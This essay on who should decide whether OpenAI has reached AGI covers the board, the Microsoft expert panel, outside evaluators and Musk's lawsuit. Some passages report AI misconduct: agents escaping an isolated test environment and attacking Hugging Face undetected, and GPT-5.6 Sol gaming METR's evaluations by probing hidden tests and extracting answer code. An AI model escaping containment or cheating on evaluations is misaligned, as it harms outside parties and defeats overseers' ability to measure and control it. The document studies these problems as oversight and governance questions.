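A board with part-time directors also depends on specialists inside the company. OpenAI had an AGI Readiness team to think about the risks of AGI, but dissolved it at the end of 2024. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team who later left, testified that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved in about two years.

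Employees might also hesitate to take bad news to the board. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that three dismissed workers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the dismissals might discourage colleagues from raising doubts about a model.

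### Five days in November 2023

The one major test of whether the board's decisions would hold came on Friday 17 November 2023, when Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo used their majority to dismiss Altman. Sutskever told him on a video call while Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, takes this account from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. The directors said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as the board's chair, and Brockman resigned from the company that day.

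Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He had expected the employees not to feel strongly either way.

The company turned against the directors within a weekend. Altman went home to San Francisco, set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls, according to a New Yorker article quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". On Monday, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire both men to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned.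 Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

Altman's return did not look inevitable at the time. Jurors in 2026 saw text messages from that week in which he asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). Murati's testimony helps explain why she signed the letter after supplying so much of the evidence against him. She said that Altman had sowed chaos and distrust among senior staff, but that she had also been "concerned about the company completely blowing up".

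Nadella had his own reasons to act quickly because Microsoft depended on OpenAI, as he later described in court. His offer of jobs let OpenAI's employees threaten to leave without risking their careers. It also protected Microsoft, which would have kept access to the people who built the models even if OpenAI had collapsed.

The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in even blunter words than his, that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think OpenAI was in them then. Toner's answer follows from the board's duty, because a charity that exists to make AGI safe might sometimes have to sacrifice its company. The directors lost because almost everyone who worked at OpenAI wanted to save it, even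 though the board had the legal power to let it collapse.

A board might still have been able to make a declaration of AGI hold, though some people conclude from these events that it never could. A declaration would have changed Microsoft's contractual rights as soon as the board made it, without anyone's help, whereas a new chief executive is powerless if the staff refuse to follow her. Employees might even have welcomed a declaration, since many of them stood to gain. The 2023 directors gave the public few reasons for dismissing Altman, but a board that declared AGI would presumably have published evidence, and could have spent months preparing people for it.

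The events of 2023 do show how the board could have been defeated without a court ruling. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. The directors then reversed their decision, and most of them gave up their seats. The same thing could have happened again if a declaration had put the employees' shares at risk, or if Microsoft had responded to one by withholding computing capacity, and new directors could then have tried to withdraw the declaration. A declaration would have been hardest to sustain if the board had made it to protect the public at the company's expense, and far easier if it made OpenAI richer.

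### The rebuilt board and the conditions of 2025

OpenAI's defenders can reply that the board of 2023 was unusually weak and no longer exists. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". Their successors include a retired general, the heads of two large financial companies and several people with long careers on other boards. Campbell worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. The appointments of Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, partly address that concern.

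The attorneys general of Delaware and California also attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. They give the Foundation these powers over the Group:

- **Directors.** Only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, and it can remove them.
- **Major changes.** The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company, change its stated mission or, in most cases, create new shares that carry a vote on directors.
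- **Safety.** The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security.
- **Releases.** The committee can require safeguards for a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The committee's chair, currently Kolter, must not sit on the Group's board but must receive all the information its directors regularly receive. This is stricter than OpenAI's earlier arrangement. When Kolter joined the committee in 2024, OpenAI announced that its members included Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions.

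The conditions also require the Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. This removes much of the conflict between the two boards on those issues, but it is uncertain whether a declaration of AGI would count as one. It plainly would if the question was whether the system was too dangerous to sell. But if the question was whether Microsoft was still owed its revenue share, the Group's lawyers could have argued that this was an ordinary commercial matter and that the directors could therefore consider investors' losses. Under the October 2025 contract, a declaration would have affected mainly commercial rights.

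Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's announcement of its conditions gives anyone the power to declare AGI. Not For Private Gain compares the old structure with the new one and concludes that the Foundation has lost its right to govern AGI, keeping only the power over directors and the approval of safety decisions. It calls this "a poignant loss" but considers the final terms a substantial improvement on what OpenAI first proposed.

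Shareholders have some power over directors too. Not For Private Gain found in the Group's corporate filings that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the Group's board in any twelve months, which would be three directors on a board of nine. If each share carried one vote, these other shareholders could not have reached two-thirds without Microsoft when the restructuring closed. With Microsoft, they would have needed about nine-tenths of the shares that the Foundation did not own. That would have been hard but possible after a decision that cost every investor money. A director removed from the Group's board this way would still have had his vote at the Foundation.

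The attorneys general can do more than they could in 2023. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or giving up its special rights over directors, and California can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. California's officials meet members of the Foundation's board twice a year and senior Group staff every quarter, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about the terms. These provisions make it harder for OpenAI to remove the board's formal power, but they would not have stopped 700 employees from resigning.

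They also don't guarantee that bad news reaches the board. Kolter must receive whatever the Group's directors receive, but Toner and McCauley complained that managers told directors too little. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, nobody had detected the escape. A committee that can halt a model cannot act on behaviour the company has not noticed. The memorandum gives the Foundation a right to use the Group's staff and resources but does not require it to provide the safety committee with any, contrary to the *Report Card*'s claim that California's terms require the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

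Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal complicates that claim, since the directors did try to impose their judgement and succeeded for a few days. But he is right that the restructured board has yet to show publicly that it can overrule management on something it badly wants. Until the board does so, nobody can know how effective its new powers are.

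### DeepMind's ethics board and Anthropic's trust

Other AI companies have tried different ways to keep AGI out of purely commercial hands. Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in 2014, after the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that the two companies had signed an agreement giving this board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Google had not named the board's members. The founders also spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. Google has since merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

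On paper, DeepMind's ethics board had more power than OpenAI's directors, because it would have controlled the technology rather than only announcing that it existed. But Google owned the laboratory, paid for its computers and employed its staff. If Google had refused to hand over an AGI, the board would have had little public support, because its members and rules were secret, and the founders would have had to enforce the agreement against their own employer. There is no public record of any decisions by the ethics board, so outsiders cannot tell whether it failed or never had to decide anything. OpenAI's nonprofit at least has legal control of the company, and that control is public.

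Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, chose a design that does not require anyone to declare that AGI has been reached. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023, have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that at first let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It was due to gain the right to elect a majority as set dates passed and the company met funding milestones. Christiano was one of the first five trustees, but he left to work for the US government.

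Because the trustees choose directors, they can influence the company before anyone agrees on a definition of AGI. If the company's behaviour changes gradually, they can respond by electing different people, without having to identify the day on which a model became AGI. But they act slowly and indirectly. A trustee who thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous system could not stop the release herself, and the directors she had helped to elect might disagree with her. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

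OpenAI's Foundation appoints every director of the business, but most of the people it appoints are its own board members. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its directors, but they choose only part of the board. A nonprofit that appointed the whole board of the business and shared few or no directors with it would be stronger than either arrangement. Its members would then know less about the technology, so they would need the right to question staff and examine models without going through management.

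### A veto and the only say

The case for OpenAI's board supports giving it a veto, which lets a board stop something other people want to do, much better than it supports giving it the only say. A board with the only say can make a finding that everyone else must accept.

Directors need only serious doubts about a new model's safety to veto its release. They do not have to work out whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If managers have not given them the evidence, they can use the veto to get it, by refusing approval until it arrives. If the veto turns out to be a mistake, they can release the model a few months later. To declare AGI, however, they would need positive evidence about a large part of the economy, and a mistaken declaration would transfer valuable rights at once. A veto could still provoke a revolt like that of 2023, but the employees and investors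 would be fighting over a delay, which is easier to accept than a permanent loss.

Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit directors had to determine that a system was AGI before they could use their power to keep AGI out of commercial use. The Safety and Security Committee can now halt a release without calling the system AGI. This is a better safeguard because a model can be too dangerous to sell long before it meets the Charter's definition, and a system that meets the definition might be safe.

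A veto over the finding itself would have the opposite effect. If a regulator or outside experts could find that OpenAI had reached AGI, and the finding placed new duties on the company, the board could use its veto to excuse the company from those duties. The directors could reasonably present evidence and ask for an appeal, but they should not be able to block the finding.

Once a separate power controls releases, an AGI declaration under a contract like Microsoft's mostly decides how two companies divide money and technology, and the Foundation owns a large part of one of them. The nonprofit's duty to humanity is a good reason to let its directors stop a release they think is dangerous, even at great cost to investors, but it gives Microsoft no reason to accept their word that a particular model is AGI.

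## Verification by an outside expert panel

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that Microsoft would no longer have to accept the OpenAI board's judgment that the company had reached AGI. Under the published terms, "an independent expert panel" would decide whether to verify any such declaration by OpenAI. If the panel verified it, OpenAI would stop owing Microsoft a share of new revenue, and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's research methods, which was due to end in 2030 anyway.

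The panel suited Microsoft. The article *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that Microsoft had an obvious incentive "to add friction" to any declaration of AGI. OpenAI was in a weak position to refuse because it stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish its restructuring by New Year's Eve.

### What the companies did not publish

TechRadar pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI gave the panel only one sentence in their joint announcement. Edwards (2025) reported in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel or how they would choose its members. A week later, The Decoder added that there was no clear definition of AGI and no information about the panel's criteria. It concluded that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. That may be too harsh, since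 a truly independent panel could have rejected OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI. But outsiders had no way to check how independent the panel would be.

| What the companies did not publish | What depended on it |
|---|---|
| Members | Whether anyone on the panel could judge "most economically valuable work", or only AI models |
| Appointment | Whether one company could choose a majority, or stall by refusing to name anyone |
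| Criteria | Whether physical work counted, for example |
| Access | Whether the panel could test the model or only read what OpenAI sent |
| Standard of proof | Whether "probably AGI" was enough |
| Deadline | How long OpenAI would keep paying while it waited |
| Appeal | Whether anyone could correct a mistake |

"Verify" could mean that the panel had to decide for itself whether the system was AGI, or only whether OpenAI had reasonable grounds for saying so. A panel that thought OpenAI was probably wrong, but not unreasonable, would have refused to verify the claim under the first reading and verified it under the second.

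The lack of a deadline for the panel could have been expensive for OpenAI. By the end of 2025 its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year, and at that rate Microsoft's 20 per cent share comes to about $2 billion every six months. Microsoft would have gained that much if the panel had taken six months longer to agree, unless verification took effect from the date of the declaration.

Access to evidence would have mattered just as much. OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks, GDPval, covers 44 occupations and is closer to the Charter's definition than most benchmarks. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that the company left GDPval out of both the announcement and the safety document for GPT-6 Astra. No score could have proved whether Astra was AGI, because the test consists of single tasks and not whole jobs. But a panel would surely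 have wanted to see the result, and it would have needed the right to demand evidence to be certain of getting it.

Later disclosures appear to fill none of these gaps. The February 2026 joint statement, which Willison quotes, confirmed the process without describing it. The contract that became public at the Musk trial, reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, dates from 2019, six years before the panel. The April 2026 terms left the panel with little or nothing to verify. The companies have never said whether they had appointed anyone to it by then.

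### A check on false claims but not on silence

Under the published terms, the panel could reject a declaration of AGI but could not initiate one. Microsoft had no stated right to ask the panel to examine a system that OpenAI had said nothing about.

This was commercially reasonable. A false claim of AGI would have cost Microsoft money, so it needed protection from one. If OpenAI had reached AGI and not said so, OpenAI would have lost the most, because it would have kept paying out a fifth of its revenue. Microsoft would only have remained under the limits on computing power for AGI models it built with OpenAI's technology, and the companies had set those limits high.

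People outside the contract would have had more reason to object. OpenAI could have avoided outside judgement of its most powerful system by never claiming that it was AGI. Rival cloud companies would then have remained shut out for as long as Azure kept its exclusive rights, and the public would have had no finding to rely on.

The companies could have closed this gap by letting Microsoft or the OpenAI Foundation refer a system to the panel. They could also have had the panel examine OpenAI's best model every year, so that a review would not depend on someone first claiming that OpenAI had reached AGI. But regular reviews would also have given the panel more chances to make a mistake.

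### Five experts, and who picks them

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century why a group of fairly good judges can be right more often than any one of its members. Suppose five experts judge independently whether a system is AGI, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The chance that exactly three are right is 30.9 per cent, that exactly four are right is 36.0 per cent, and that all five are right is 16.8 per cent, so the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time.

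Adding more experts to a panel helps less and less. If experts judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a panel of three reaches a correct majority 78 per cent of the time, and a panel of seven does so 87 per cent of the time. If the experts are usually wrong, a majority vote is less accurate than a single expert. Five who are each right 40 per cent of the time reach a correct majority only 32 per cent of the time.

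Independence is hard to achieve because the panel's members would probably all read the same evidence. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that this evidence misleads all of them, perhaps because the test questions were in the model's training data, and that each expert is right 87.5 per cent of the time when the evidence is sound. Each expert is then right 70 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), but a majority of five is right only 79 per cent of the time. Adding more experts could not raise that figure above 80 per cent.

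Changing the number of votes needed also shifts the risk from one company to the other. In the next table, the experts are again independent, and each is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the system is AGI.

| Votes needed to verify | Chance of verifying a system that is AGI | Chance of verifying one that is not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.2% |

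Requiring a unanimous vote would have protected Microsoft best, but the panel would also have rejected five out of six sound declarations. OpenAI would have preferred a simple majority, especially if it could try again after a refusal. Over five attempts, if the panel's errors were independent, it would have a 59 per cent chance of wrongly verifying at least one system under the majority rule and a 14 per cent chance if four votes were needed. The same arithmetic applies to yearly reviews, so a panel that meets often needs a stricter rule or a long gap after each refusal.

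An expert panel is not much help if its members vote for whoever appointed them. In commercial arbitration, each side commonly names one person, and those two agree on a chair. If both appointees always support their own side, the chair decides alone, and the panel is no more accurate than one expert. The appointees may still help by pointing out errors in the other side's case. But if they could not agree on a chair, the delay would have benefited Microsoft, which would have kept its rights. An outside body, such as the International Chamber of Commerce, could have broken the deadlock by appointing the chair.

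### Expert determination in contract law

Companies often hand technical disputes to an outside expert, a procedure lawyers call expert determination. When one firm buys another, for example, the final price may depend on how much cash and debt the acquired firm had on the day of the sale. If the two sides disagree about a figure, each sends its numbers and arguments to an independent accountant. The accountant investigates the question set out in the contract and gives an answer that binds both sides. An arbitrator works more like a private judge and usually decides questions of law as well as fact.

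Courts rarely reopen an expert's answer. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, a dispute about sales figures that accountants had settled, the English Court of Appeal upheld the result because the accountants had done what the contract asked of them. An expert's answer binds the parties even if it is mistaken, unless the expert departed from the instructions in a way that matters. In *Penton v Informa* (2018), the Delaware Court of Chancery treated such an expert as someone who settles specific factual disputes, with no general power to decide legal questions unless the contract grants one.

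If the AGI panel had worked this way, it could have settled the matter within months without disclosing OpenAI's secrets to a court. Both companies would have had to accept its decision even if it was wrong. The losing side's best argument would have been that the experts had answered the wrong question. If the October 2025 contract kept the 2019 wording, "a highly autonomous system", Microsoft could have made that argument against a panel that counted several models together.

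Accountants can rely on standards that set out in great detail how to count cash and debt, but the panel would have had no comparable standard for counting economically valuable work, because none exists. The experts would therefore have been deciding largely what the contract meant, which is the question courts are most willing to decide for themselves.

### The committees that rule on credit events

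Financial firms have a procedure for a similar problem, in which billions of dollars depend on whether an event has occurred. A credit default swap works roughly like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults or has another "credit event". Sometimes it is debatable whether one has occurred, for instance when a struggling government gets its lenders to accept less than it owes them. Since 2009, committees under the rules of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade body, have decided such questions for most of the market at once.

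Under the long-standing rules, a full committee has fifteen voting members: ten from banks that deal in swaps and five from investment firms. At least twelve, or 80 per cent, must agree before the committee can rule that a credit event has occurred. If neither yes nor no gets that many votes, the question goes to three outside reviewers, who consider arguments for both sides. All three must agree to reject the answer most members preferred if it had a clear majority, but two are enough if the committee was more evenly divided.

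In the Greek debt crisis, for example, the committee for Europe ruled unanimously on 1 March 2012 that Greece's planned debt exchange was not yet a credit event. Eight days later, after Greece had used new legal powers to force the exchange on lenders who had refused it, the committee ruled unanimously that a credit event had occurred, and sellers had to pay. The first ruling left the committee free to consider the question again when the facts changed. An AGI panel would have needed the same freedom, since a model that falls short in March might have a successor that qualifies by December.

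A committee can also act when the party with the most to hide does not come forward. A firm that has bought or sold a credit default swap can submit a question, and the committee takes it up if a member agrees to, so the borrower does not have to declare its own default. Microsoft and OpenAI, by contrast, gave the right to start the process to OpenAI, the company whose system was in question.

The committees' obvious weakness is that their members may trade the swaps they rule on. Market participants tolerate this partly because the committees publish how each member voted, and partly because the firms have to keep doing business with one another and may be on the other side next time. Neither safeguard would have worked well for a decision about AGI, which involved two companies and probably a single ruling. The evidence is also different, because rulings on credit events rely on public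 information, such as a missed payment, whereas the best evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company that built it.

### A measurement that needed a ruling

Better tests would not have removed the need for judgement. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the software abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. METR's measure, the time horizon, is the number of hours a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

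Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, Sol slipped code into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

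METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which put Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but left so little data on long tasks that the plausible range ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. If a contract had set the threshold at 40 hours, a working week, Sol would have failed under METR's usual rule and passed under either of the others.

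The usual rule is easy to defend, since an employer who asks for working software does not want a forged test result. But METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. An AGI panel would probably have had to work the same way, using informed judgement where the measurements were unreliable and getting some of its evidence from the company under review.

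METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators have usually had to work with whatever companies chose to give them. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote that evaluators often got limited access to models, limited information and little time. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, three outside researchers investigated. They spent two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis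 to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies and four others signed a White House document that included a voluntary promise to use an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

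The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quoted two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared losing trade secrets, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

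Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's other researchers who work with Anthropic cannot see what the six are doing. Anthropic gives less freedom to evaluators it has worked with less. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

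OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's arrangement with METR. It draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and the reports already mentioned.

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
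| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
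| OpenAI: Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The blogger thezvi welcomed the four agreements but thought they delivered much less than Altman had pledged, because the projects are brief, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled hearing evaluators haggle over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already made his pledge.

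None of these evaluators has been asked whether any model is AGI. Their work is still relevant to the panel because it shows what access outsiders can get and that companies can publish rules for that access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI and Microsoft published nothing on any of these subjects for the panel in October 2025.

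### Independence, access and expertise

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says an outside evaluator needs expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. These conditions are sensible, but few organisations can meet them all.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should be an embedded evaluator there. Faculty may do excellent work, but a panel member with a comparable tie to Microsoft or OpenAI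 would have struggled to persuade the losing side to accept a close decision.

METR is further removed from the companies' money. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although its *Featured Research* discloses that it accepts access and free use of models. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR has been a separate organisation for years, so this is hardly evidence of bias, but it does show how small the field is. A panel that excluded everyone with such a link might have had few members left who could test a leading model.

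Access can also make evaluators dependent, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who gets it. An evaluator might soften its findings to be invited back the following year. METR's experience with Anthropic is some evidence against this. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it did not "adequately" support its own conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. But this is only one case, and Anthropic was trying to show that it welcomed scrutiny. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

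The Charter's definition is also hard for experts to apply because it concerns the whole economy. Someone who can detect a model cheating at a programming test may know little about nursing or freight. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that broader evaluations bring in more sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said of systems of several AI agents, a much narrower subject than most economically valuable work.

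A neutral panel is still better than either company's board at settling a bill between the two. The companies could have made the panel stronger by dividing the work. Technical evaluators with deep access could have tested the system and written up the evidence. A separate panel, including labour economists and people experienced in judging disputes, could then have ruled on that evidence, with the power to question the evaluators and order more tests. Its members would not have needed to know how to run a model, so the companies could have chosen them mainly for their independence. But five people relying on a single report would all be exposed to the same errors, so a second team of testers would have improved the decision more than extra seats on the panel.

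## Decision by a court or a government

The expert panel of October 2025 could act only after OpenAI had claimed AGI. A court can consider the question even if the company says nothing, as long as somebody sues. Elon Musk sued in 2024, asking a court to rule that OpenAI had already built AGI and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it.

### Musk's request for a ruling

In their *Complaint*, Musk's lawyers, Chu, Heinrich and colleagues (2024), asked a state court in San Francisco to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. They also asked for the same ruling on Q*, a secretive OpenAI project that Reuters had reported on, or on other models in development.

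The lawyers' evidence on GPT-4 came mostly from exams. The model had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. It had scored 77 per cent on an exam for sommeliers. The lawyers also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had called GPT-4 "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

This was weak evidence under the Charter's definition. The lawyers claimed that GPT-4 surpassed people at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", which is much less than the definition's standard of most economically valuable work, and exam results provide little evidence of autonomy. On an ordinary reading, an incomplete version of AGI is also not yet AGI.

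Musk accepted that the licence left the decision to OpenAI's board, so he had to explain why a judge should make it instead. His lawyers argued that the board could no longer be trusted with it. They alleged in the complaint that Altman had hand-picked the directors who joined after his return in November 2023, and that the new board had "every reason to delay" a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI and would keep putting it off. They called the new directors "ill equipped by design" to make an independent determination, in a passage reprinted in *Battle of the Tech Titans, Musk v. Altman*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

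Microsoft reportedly feared the opposite, that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Musk's worry had some merit, because Microsoft would never have challenged the board for failing to declare AGI, and neither donors nor the public could have forced the board to declare it. But Musk also owned a competing AI company, xAI, and a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have seriously harmed two of its rivals.

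Musk withdrew the state case in June 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. In the new complaint, part of which appears in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), he mainly wanted the court to declare Microsoft's licence void. As a fallback, if the licence was valid, he now wanted a ruling that GPT-4, two later versions of it and OpenAI's next models were AGI. He relied on the Declaratory Judgment Act, which lets a federal court state people's rights in a real dispute without ordering anyone to pay or do anything.

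### How AGI dropped out of the case

Musk's case narrowed before it reached a jury. In May 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that emails from 2015 to 2019 did not amount to an express contract but let Musk argue that the parties' conduct implied one, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025). In a filing of 10 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) said four of the 26 original claims were still set for trial against it: unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. None was a request to interpret Microsoft's licence. Musk then dropped his fraud claims two days before jury selection, according to a Fortune report listed by AI Law Wiki.

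The table shows what he asked for at each stage. The last two rows rely on OpenAI's account.

| Filing | Main requests | Ruling on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| State complaint, February 2024 | Open research, no private profit from OpenAI's assets, repayment of money | GPT-4, and Q* or other models in development |
| Federal complaint, August 2024 | A declaration that Microsoft's licence was void | GPT-4, its later versions and the next models, if the licence was valid |
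| Notice of remedies, January 2026 | More than $100 billion from the nonprofit, payable to Musk | None |
| Amended notice, April 2026 | Repayment to the nonprofit, court supervision of OpenAI, removal of Altman and Brockman, reversal of the 2025 restructuring | None |

Observer reported during the trial that Musk was still seeking a legal ruling on whether OpenAI's models were approaching AGI. This report conflicts with OpenAI's list and probably repeats Musk's requests from 2024. OpenAI had a motive to describe Musk's case narrowly, because it was arguing that he had changed his demands too late. But it also quoted the transcript of a March hearing at which Musk's lawyer agreed that Musk sought the same remedy on all four claims.

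Gonzalez Rogers also kept the trial away from the technology. She told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reports, and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The jurors had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity.

The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI never ruled on the merits. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that he had sued too late, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk had filed his federal case in August 2024, so the harm had to date from after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second. International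 Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports a cut-off of November 2021 for a third claim. That was probably the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its trust, because Musk added Microsoft to the case in November 2024.

The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have departed from it. She adopted it at once and dismissed all the claims, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury. The verdict form, shown in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), has answers only to the questions about time limits. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether GPT-4 or any other model was AGI.

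Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Some coverage makes this easy to confuse with an appeal that xAI filed in July in a trade-secret case (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's own appeal would first concern the time limits. If he won, he could expect a trial about a charity's promises, which probably wouldn't address AGI.

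### What courts do well and badly

Courts are good at obtaining evidence that people would rather withhold. Musk's lawsuit made public a contract that OpenAI and Microsoft had kept private for seven years, and former directors had to answer questions under oath from lawyers for both sides.

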